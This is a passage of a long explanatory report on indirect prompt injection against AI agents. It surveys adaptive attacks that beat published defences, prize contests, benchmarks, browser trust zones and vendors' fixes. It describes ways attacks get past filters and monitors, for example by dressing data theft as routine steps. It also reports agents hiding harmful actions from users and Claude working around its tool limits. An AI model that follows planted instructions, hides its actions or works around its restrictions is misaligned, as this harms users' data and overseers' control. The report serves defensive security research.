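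Willison approved of Lockdown Mode because it relies on hard rules, but said its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect against a determined attacker. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has not fully dealt with some risks of network access, though it did not quite say that ChatGPT's defaults are unreliable. It put "Elevated Risk" labels on several features that involve network access, including internet access in Codex. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, recommended Lockdown Mode to people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle, and said it was not meant for everyone.

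OpenAI does not guarantee that even this mode prevents leaks, since data may still leave through an app that remains connected. The mode does not affect network access in Codex or change ChatGPT's memory, and users can turn it off for a single chat. A planted note could therefore stay in memory until the user opens a chat with the mode off.

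## October 2025 onwards: defences tested against attackers who adapt

Zvika Babo got past OpenAI's ban on altered web addresses by designing his second attack around it. Most published tests of guardrails don't include attacks designed around the defence being tested. Researchers run the defence against a collection of known attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

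Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading that figure can be. They tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and revised their attacks until more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke is a Google product.

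### Why a fixed set of attacks is easy to stop

Many tests of agents use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, chat, bank payments and travel bookings. It plants instructions in the material the agent reads and checks which tools the agent then uses. AgentDojo's standard attack is a hand-written template that has been public since 2024. A developer can train a filter to recognise that template, but the filter may still miss attacks worded differently.

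A new model may also resist the attack template because it has seen it before. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that the template worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence in place, and they suspected that newer models had seen such texts in training. A useless filter tested on such a model would appear to stop nearly every attack.

Image-recognition researchers had the same trouble years earlier. They published many defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences now get weaker tests than image defences did a decade ago. In most other security work, testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because an attacker can study a product for as long as it is on sale.

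### Propose, observe, revise

An adaptive attacker revises an attack to get past the particular defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop: propose attacks, score them, select the best and update.

Suppose a filter scans each email before an assistant reads it, and an attacker wants the assistant to forward the user's tax documents. The attacker sets up a copy of the system and tries three emails. The filter blocks the first. The second gets through, but the assistant ignores it. The third makes the assistant look for the documents, but it never sends them. A fixed test would record three failures, but the attacker writes new versions of the third email and keeps testing them until one works or the money runs out.

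To compare versions, the attacker needs a score. Ma and colleagues use the success rate itself. If x is the planted text and C is a set of requests a user might make, then

ASR(x) = (requests in C during which the agent carries out the attacker's goal) ÷ (all requests in C)

and the attacker searches for the x with the highest value. The score covers several requests because the attacker can't know what the user will have asked for when the agent reads the text.

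The search is easier for an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers, because a program can use them to calculate which change of wording would bring the model closer to the action the attacker wants. An attacker without that access has to learn from the agent's behaviour, but can get another language model to suggest the changes.

### Eight defences on two small models

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences this way some months before Nasr and colleagues did. The tests used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and 100 test cases. In half the cases the attacker wanted to steal data, which required the agent to read the data with one tool and send it out with another.

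Each attack combined an instruction with an extra string of characters, which a program adjusted until the model complied. Such strings usually look like gibberish, so one defence flagged improbable text. Zhan and colleagues countered it with a method that builds readable strings. To get past detectors, they adjusted the string to fool both the detector and the agent. On the Vicuna agent, a trained detector caught 61 per cent of the original attacks and 1 per cent of the adapted ones.

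The defences had looked useful against the original attacks, which worked on Vicuna 56 per cent of the time with no defence and 12 per cent with the best one. Every defence tested let through more than half of the adapted attacks. But the models were old and weak, and few real attackers can see inside the model they are attacking. The experiment is good evidence that the defences relied on attacks looking a certain way, but its success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would work on a commercial assistant.

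### Gemini 2.5 and the old attacks

Google DeepMind ran a similar test on its own commercial models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, through an email or a calendar event. An effective attack on Gemini 2.0 with no defence cost less than $10 to produce.

They then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and attacked each with three automated methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks revised against the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it. In the other eight, the older attacks did better, perhaps because the defended model's responses contained little information that could be used to improve the attacks. Tests should therefore include both the old attacks and the revised ones.

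Google used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. When Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts built to beat Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one. They wrote that this test alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5. A method called TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack, had a success rate on Gemini 2.5 of 94.6 per cent when it sent data out through a calendar event and 53.6 per cent when it used email. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference.

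Training did help, reducing the attacks' success rate by about 47 per cent on average across methods. One method, which searches for effective strings of random characters, succeeded in 98.6 per cent of calendar cases on Gemini 2.0 and in none on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues had more success when they put a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. With the warning, TAP attacks succeeded in 10.8 per cent of calendar cases on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. This is encouraging, but it comes from one attack method in one scenario. The warning would also get in the way of a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

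### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Gemini study, tested a wider range of defences and tried harder to break them. Two of the 12 defences guard against jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers changes the model through training. The best attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers, but little can be inferred from this about attacks that arrive in a stranger's email.

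The other ten guard against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks text that comes from outside, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text so that the model keeps following it. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text, because the user's request was missing from the second run.

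The researchers searched for attacks in four ways and chose the most promising for each defence.

- The gradient method uses the model's internal numbers to choose better words. They used it only on RPO and consider such methods still unreliable for language models.
- In reinforcement learning, a program trains an attacking model on its own results. The attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case.
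- The evolutionary search keeps a pool of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and their results, then wrote new versions eight at a time, while another model scored them from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries to the target for each scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

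The evolutionary search attacked seven of the defences, all on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo. The second column of the table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed with each defence in place.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
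| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel are less directly relevant to sending because they involved no tools. The attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase or do a different task, and attacks using reinforcement learning got past both defences in every case.

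PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. MELON had stopped every fixed attack. It runs the agent twice and assumes that planted text has the same effect both times, so an attacker who knows the design can write text that has a different effect in each run. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 95 per cent of cases with that knowledge and 76 per cent without it.

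Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing a detector would recognise as hostile. They described the action the attacker wanted as a routine step required by the user's task, such as notifying a colleague before reading out a list of guests. A detector strict enough to block these texts would also block a lot of legitimate office email.

The reported attack success rate of "above 90 per cent for most" defences depends partly on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, and the adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defence. With a defence, it succeeded in between 47 and 81 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates but did not test that.

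They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the planted text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios.

### What a success rate counts

An adaptive success rate of 90 per cent means that the search found at least one working text within 800 queries in nine out of ten scenarios, not that nine out of ten malicious emails work. It usually found one quickly. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries without a defence and at most 46 with one.

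The two kinds of rate differed widely in the human contest. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try and the search ran only once. Yet most individual submissions failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4 per cent with MELON.

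If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker needs 6 attempts for an even chance of success when p is 11.1 per cent, and 173 when it is 0.4 per cent. MELON's added delay is therefore useful, but an attacker could still make that many attempts in an afternoon.

These percentages are rough. In another scenario, contestants' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with PromptGuard in place (23.8 per cent) than without it (9.3 per cent). The filter is very unlikely to have helped them, and more likely different people took part or contestants reused texts that had worked before. Real attempts also aren't independent, because people who revise an attack should improve with practice.

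A real attacker can practise in private. Radware's researchers needed many tries to build ShadowLeak, but a victim would have received only the finished email. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects users less than it seems to, unless the developer notices the practice runs.

### A cheaper attacker

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of help. For example, the search for text that would get past a detector used the detector's confidence that each text was an attack, which an outsider normally can't see. Their tests show that these defences can be broken, but not how hard it would be for an ordinary criminal to break them.

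Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to answer that. Their attacker isn't told which defence is active or what the user has asked for, and is given only whether each attempt worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses those results to guess what kind of defence might be responsible, then rewrites the attack. It gets six rounds. The test covers 389 combinations of user task and attacker goal, in banking, travel and Slack.

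On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, these were some of the results.

| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

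Six rounds of rewriting got attacks past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases, so its score of zero was misleading. It still roughly halved the attack success rate compared with no defence. DataFilter, a language model that rewrites outside text to remove instructions, did less well. Progent and DRIFT did best. They restrict what the agent may do, so they don't have to recognise the attack. However, DRIFT also blocked many legitimate actions.

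The six-round attack rarely worked on newer models. With no defence, it succeeded in 8.7 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is real progress, but six rounds is a short test. GPT-5 Mini also looked immune to the fixed attack until Nasr and colleagues searched for longer.

### When the user leaves the action open

Success rates in AutoDojo depended heavily on how much the user had specified, and Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks on that basis. A user might ask an agent to pay £40 to a named plumber, which settles both the action and its details. The user might ask it to pay the plumber's latest invoice, which supplies the amount and the account number. Or the user might ask it to do whatever the plumber requests by email. Ma and colleagues call this last kind of task "action-open", because outside text determines what the agent does.

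On action-open tasks, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 54.2 per cent of cases, about twice the overall rate, according to the paper's updated results (its abstract gives 64 per cent). The other filters and the defences that only change the prompt also did substantially worse on these tasks.

This problem extends beyond one filter. Detectors look for text that gives the agent instructions, on the assumption that an invoice or a hotel review shouldn't contain any. But when the user has told the agent to do what an email asks, the email is supposed to contain requests. A planted request to send a document to an accountant then looks the same as a genuine one, and a filter that removed every request would also remove those the user wants carried out.

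Success rates differed across the three simulated workplaces for a similar reason. Against PIGuard, the attack succeeded in 56.3 per cent of banking cases and 8.6 per cent of travel cases. Three-quarters of the banking tasks left the action or its details open, while most travel tasks were precise and none left the action open. The attacker's goals were also simpler in banking, usually a single payment with the wrong details. In travel, the agent often had to find private information and then email it out.

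OpenAI's advice to give narrow instructions therefore has some experimental support. But people use an assistant largely to avoid spelling everything out. If someone asks it to answer the emails that arrived overnight, the senders of those emails decide most of what it does.

### Contests with prizes

Automated testing still misses some attacks that people find, so developers also pay the public to look for them. Microsoft ran an early contest of this kind, LLMail-Inject, from December 2024 to February 2025. Entrants developed attacks against specific defences, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

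The security company Gray Swan has since run larger contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

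Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the same calculation as for MELON, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Opus, and about 8 against Gemini. Contestants beat Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

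Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper limit for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. Unlike a stranger sending an email, contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

The researchers also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model, in 44 to 81 per cent of cases. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore get a reassuring result whether or not the model is safe.

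Large attack counts can also mislead, because many of the attacks may be nearly identical. The contest's software removed only exact duplicates, and one family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research suggesting that a big collection of attacks may be largely one attack repeated. Training on more attacks left agents in that research easier to hijack. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 shows that training can help, so the variety of the attacks may matter more than their number.

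Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a newer three-week contest that tested production agents together with the software that surrounds the model in actual use. The newer contest should be more informative for users, because the earlier one tested models in scenarios Gray Swan had written. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan also relaunched its contest website in October with $300,000 in prizes.

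Most of the organisers have products to sell. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises the company's own guardrails against prompt injection alongside the contest. Reflection and other AI companies help pay for the contests that test their models, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper with Dziemian. The contest did hide the models' names from the attackers, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States took part and received the full data. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the security vendor CrowdStrike announced its own $100,000 contest in August, an online game open to anyone who can type.

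### FrontierBreach

In November 2026, PromptArmor published a ranking of current models on *FrontierBreach*, which adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attacks are based on those PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
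|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the 21 models in the original test, attacks succeeded in 34.9 per cent of cases. GPT-6 Astra failed less than a quarter as often as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer versions were not always safer. Attacks succeeded in 50.0 per cent of cases on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, compared with 31.4 per cent on the earlier Kimi K3. The margins of error for the top models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

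PromptArmor earns its money from companies that worry about the AI products they buy, so it gains from alarming results. It also claims to have the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. But it gives several large AI companies good marks in its ranking, and its earlier findings held up well enough that vendors changed their products.

The Gemini study gives a bigger reason to be cautious about the low scores in FrontierBreach. PromptArmor generates its attacks from methods that have already worked elsewhere, and apparently gives every model the same cases. In a similar test, attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time, but an attack rewritten for that model then succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time. The low scores are a good sign, but someone who spent a few weeks attacking only Gemini 4 Carbon might well succeed more than 2.4 per cent of the time.

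### Attempts outside the laboratory

In August 2026, the AI security company Adversa reported that in its own tests, encrypted text passed the filters of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in about 40 per cent of some 20 tries. The filters presumably could not decode text that the model could. With so few tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. The attack needed far less effort than Nasr and colleagues' searches.

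There is less evidence about attacks by criminals. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, saw a campaign of invoice-fraud emails in October 2026. Invoices suit attackers because, when a user asks an agent to pay the bills, whoever wrote the bills chooses the amount and the account number. But Sublime's sighting doesn't establish that an agent paid an invoice or gave away any data.

The leaks that Noma, Radware, PromptArmor and Check Point described were also demonstrations by researchers, with no known victim. There may still have been victims, since users may not notice a successful theft. Gray Swan's contestants regularly got agents to do harm and then report back as if nothing had happened, and ShadowLeak sent its data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it leave.

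## January 2026: why the guardrails are called ad hoc, and what developers reply

Dan Goodin covered ZombieAgent in Ars Technica on 8 January 2026, the day Radware published it, as an example of a wider problem. In his view, developers build guardrails ad hoc, so each one blocks a particular technique without fixing the underlying class of flaw. Researchers then adjust the technique, and the developer adds another guardrail.

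ZombieAgent fits this description well, because OpenAI had banned altered addresses after ShadowLeak and the new attack used unaltered ones. But the pattern could have several causes, some of which reflect worse on developers than others.

### A flaw with no known cure

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks developers may only ever be able to treat the symptoms of prompt injection rather than fix the underlying flaw. David C, one of its technical directors, wrote that it was "very possible" that nobody would ever fully mitigate such attacks, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He told buyers to beware of products claiming to "stop" prompt injection and warned developers about filters that block known bad phrases.

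OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser is an example of treating the symptoms. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas and gave it a simulator to practise on. The attacking model drafts a text to plant, sees how the agent would reason and respond, and revises the text before settling on a final version. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outsiders. In late 2025 this process found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI retrained the agent to resist them. The company expects to continue this work for years.

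Planted text keeps fooling models because no one has found a full fix. But stolen data leaves through ordinary software, which developers know how to restrict, so the lack of a fix doesn't explain why the data can still get out. Salesforce, for example, needed no advance in AI to notice that a domain on its trusted list had expired.

The NCSC's advice also treats the model and its surroundings separately. In August 2026 it published interim guidance for organisations that run agents, and formal guidance will later replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that it told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, to deny agents network access by default where possible, and to make sure they could halt an agent immediately.

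### Isolation that browsers already had

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 report from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that browsers with built-in agents have lost a protection that ordinary browsers have had for decades. The same-origin policy stops code on one website from reading a user's data on another, so a recipe page can't read the webmail open in the next tab. But the agent can read both, because the browser uses the user's logins for the agent's requests. If text on the recipe page persuades the agent to fetch something from the mailbox, the policy doesn't prevent it.

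Trail of Bits divides such a browser into four trust zones:

- the chat, including the agent's record of what it has done
- the servers of the company that provides the model
- the websites the user visits, each of which should be separate from the others
- the wider internet, including the attacker's pages

It then names four violations, according to which way data moves between the zones.

| Violation | What happens | Example |
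|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text enters the chat | The agent reads a planted instruction on the recipe page |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent reads the user's webmail |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Data from the chat changes something on a website or in the browser | The agent logs the user in to an account that the attacker controls |
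| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the chat goes to the wider internet | The agent requests an address containing a line from an email |

INJECTION alone can make the agent give false answers. Combined with CTX_OUT, it leaks the chat, and with CTX_IN as well, it leaks the mailbox. Those three are close to Willison's lethal trifecta. REV_CTX_IN adds a danger that the trifecta doesn't cover, since a user who doesn't realise that the account belongs to someone else may type private information into it, without the agent having to send anything.

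Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks using all four violations and found that the models' training did little to stop them. It also found that many of these browsers ran versions of Chromium, the open-source software behind Google's Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security updates, which the difficulty of fixing prompt injection doesn't excuse.

The report calls individual vulnerabilities "symptoms" of inadequate control between zones. David C says the fundamental weakness is in the model. Trail of Bits agrees that models can't reliably tell data from instructions, but puts more of the blame on the software around them, which developers can change.

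### What a general rule would cost

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The software would list every website and file whose contents had entered the chat. While the list was empty, the agent could contact any site. If the list held one site, the agent could contact only that site. If it held two or more, the agent could contact none, because nobody could tell whose text had influenced the model.

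This rule would stop an agent that had read a user's webmail from contacting an attacker's server, however the attacker worded the planted text. But it wouldn't stop a leak through the site the agent had read. In one of Trail of Bits' own attacks, on a social network, the stolen data could leave through the network's private messages. Similarly, an agent that had read only the user's inbox could still forward an email.

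The rule would also make the agent much less useful. For example, an agent asked to compare prices couldn't go from the first shop's website to the second. Trail of Bits says its proposal needs further research. For now, it suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, but concedes that this removes much of the convenience that attracts people to such products.

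Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to prefer narrow rules. Broad bans disable whole features, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does by switching off Deep Research and agent mode. Public agencies don't have to sell agents, so they can give blunter advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, suggests that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value ones.

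But many narrow repairs would have had almost no downside. For example, Google could have removed the public logging service from Antigravity's list of allowed sites without making the product noticeably worse for most users.

### One report, one repair

Outside researchers usually report one working attack at a time. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a case that went well. A link could open ChatGPT with a prompt already entered, so one click was enough to expose the user to instructions on a malicious page. Tenable reported this on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it for everyone by 30 April. The fix limited prompts that submit themselves and improved the check on web addresses, so a report of one attack can improve a more general rule.

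But a developer can close a report once the attack in it stops working, even if a close variant would still succeed, as happened with ShadowLeak. Researchers may also unknowingly report the same weakness. Tenable (2025) told OpenAI about a way to bypass url_safe in December 2024, two months after Rehberger had reported similar bypasses, and learned of his work only afterwards.

Companies' reward programmes also consider attacks one at a time. In March 2026 OpenAI began accepting reports of attacks in which text from outsiders hijacks an agent or makes it leak data. This is an improvement on 2024, when it closed Rehberger's memory report as a safety matter, but OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires the attack to work at least 50 per cent of the time. A threshold makes sense because models behave inconsistently and staff have to reproduce each report. But an attack that works one time in ten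 would still succeed against about 100 of 1,000 suitable targets. An email attack on Deep Research that OpenAI used as an example worked 50 per cent of the time in testing, so it would only just have qualified.

Google's AI bug bounty programme pays up to $20,000 but doesn't cover prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google seems to exclude the injection itself but pay for some of the flaws an injection can exploit. CyberScoop reported that Pillar Security earned a reward for one such flaw, which let an attacker run code in Antigravity even in a mode meant for cautious users. Google patched it in 53 days.

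Google doesn't appear to have neglected AI reports in particular. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bug bounty programme.

### Leaks that vendors already know about

Some vendors don't treat a reported leak as a bug. In November 2025 a researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data through images. Google classed this as "intended behavior", according to the researcher's account, quoted by Willison. Willison (2025) also pointed out that Google already listed leaks through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue, so reports of them earned no reward. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude any issue the company already knows about.

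Cursor gave a similar answer in August 2025, when the security company Zenity showed that a planted support request could make Cursor's programming agent leak a secret key. Cursor called it "a known issue" and advised users to check the tools they connect to the agent and choose only ones that read trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text into a model's input.

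The vendors that Trail of Bits approached declined coordinated disclosure, an arrangement in which the researcher and the vendor agree on when to publish. Trail of Bits therefore didn't name the products, and their users can't tell whether they are affected.

Once a company lists a whole type of leak as known, it can't blame the way bug reports arrive for leaving that type unfixed. The rule against paying twice for the same discovery may also discourage researchers from checking whether a fix is complete, since they may earn nothing for finding that it isn't. Still, the rule is reasonable, an honest warning is better than none, and Google said it was working on a fix.

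### Repairs that stay behind and features that combine

A repair often protects only the product in which someone found the flaw. OpenAI's first image check did not cover its phone apps or, later, its Mac app. Google's Antigravity is based on the editor Windsurf, whose code Google licensed for about $2.4 billion, according to Embrace The Red. When Antigravity came out in November 2025, Rehberger found that it still had the flaws he had reported to Windsurf that May. He published five vulnerabilities. Some could leak data, and others let an attacker run commands on the user's computer.

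Rehberger could only guess that the release had surprised Google's security team. Windsurf may never have passed on his reports. Either way, Google's developers could have found these flaws without inventing a new defence, by testing the code they had licensed against attacks that researchers already knew.

OpenAI has since applied one fix more widely. By March 2026, its check on web addresses covered the pages and bookmarks that the Atlas agent opens, as well as Deep Research's searches and page visits. A sandbox runs the small applications that ChatGPT creates or connects to, and it can detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent.

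Combinations of features are harder to plan for, especially when the features come from different companies. In Zenity's attack on Cursor, an outsider emailed a company's support desk. Zendesk, which handled the company's support emails, passed the message to Jira, which tracks work for programmers. A programmer then asked Cursor to deal with the resulting ticket. Each product worked as intended, but together they let a stranger's email reach an agent that could read the company's code and open web pages.

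Features within one product can combine in the same way. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how text planted on a web page could pass through ChatGPT's search feature and affect the chatbot's memory, and how private memories could then leak.

Nobody could list every such chain in advance, but developers could have checked each new feature for the three conditions of the lethal trifecta. Willison had published it two months before the Cursor case, and it describes what went wrong there.

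Narrow rules can also fail without an attacker. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude has worked around restrictions, including limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

### Security as continuing work

OpenAI doesn't accept that repeated repairs are a sign of failure. Three weeks after Goodin's article, it wrote that attackers would keep adapting and that it treated this as "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix". Most software gets regular security updates, and few people see them as evidence of carelessness by its developers.

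The history of SQL injection partly supports this. David C writes that these attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that better habits and safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. SQL injection attacks are now rare. On that timescale, three years of repairs to AI assistants is not long. But programmers had a real cure for SQL injection, parameterised queries, and the delay came from their not using it. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their products without planning for prompt injection.

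OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, has a similar problem. People fall for scams one at a time and for different reasons, but millions of users share the same model, so one well-made attack may work on many of them. The comparison also understates OpenAI's advantage, because a company can update its agent for all users at once, which it can't do with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* treated the admission as a reason to doubt the industry's whole plan for agents.

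### Making attacks more expensive

OpenAI also argues that each round of testing and repair makes attacks harder. Some evidence supports this. Radware's researchers needed many attempts to build ShadowLeak, and after OpenAI fixed the flaw, they had to send a separate request for each character.

How much this helps depends on how many people the attacker can reach with one attack. If an attack costs C dollars to develop, goes to N people and works on a share p of them, the development cost per victim is C ÷ (N × p). Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and works on 1 per cent of recipients. If the attacker sends it to 100,000 people, it works on 1,000 of them, at a cost of $10 per victim. A guardrail that doubles the development cost raises this only to $20. If the company instead stops the attack after the first 1,000 emails, it works on ten people, at a cost of $1,000 per victim.

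Against mass attacks, fixing flaws quickly therefore matters more than making them hard to exploit. OpenAI took 15 days to fix the flaw that Tenable reported in April 2025, but 81 days to stop ZombieAgent. Difficulty matters more when the attacker wants one particular person's data, though a valuable enough target may justify almost any effort or expense.

David C suggests that companies log and investigate failed tool calls. Someone refining an attack is likely to cause such failures, so the company may detect the attack before it succeeds. This works only if the attacker practises on a system the company can monitor.

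Willison rejects the idea that making attacks rarer is enough. An article in The Economist had compared AI developers to Victorian engineers, who couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron and so built their bridges stronger than necessary. Willison mostly agreed but thought the approach wrong for security, where "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. His standard is right for a rule that is supposed to make a leak impossible, but less fair for a guardrail meant only to reduce the number of victims, provided the developer describes it that way.

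### Rules that cover a class

Some newer rules cover a whole class of leaks, which is the best answer to Goodin. OpenAI's crawler rule applies regardless of the planted instruction's wording or the site it names. Anthropic's check on uploads from Claude Cowork blocks every attacker's account, not just the one in PromptArmor's demonstration.

Whether such rules are still ad hoc depends on how broadly one defines the class of attacks they are meant to stop. OpenAI's rule covers text written into a web address, but not information conveyed by the choice of address, and neither company's rule stops an email to the wrong person. If the class is prompt injection itself, every existing guardrail is ad hoc, because none removes the model's vulnerability to it.

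A more useful test is whether a rule still works after the agent has been fooled. OpenAI made this argument in March 2026 by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will fool the worker with lies, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. Because the limit doesn't depend on detecting lies, it also applies to lies nobody has tried before.

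## Rules enforced outside the model: from 2025 proposals to 2026 practice

The employer's limit on refunds works because software outside the worker's control enforces it. Since 2025, several research groups have designed whole agents on this principle. They assume that planted text will eventually fool the model, so they let ordinary software decide which tool calls go ahead and which data may leave.

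### Telling the model or blocking the request

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared rules given to a model with rules enforced on the network. The researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, gave it a tool for making web requests, and put a secret key in its context. In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, which the software fetched. An instruction planted in the page's title, description, text or links told the agent to send the key to an outside server.

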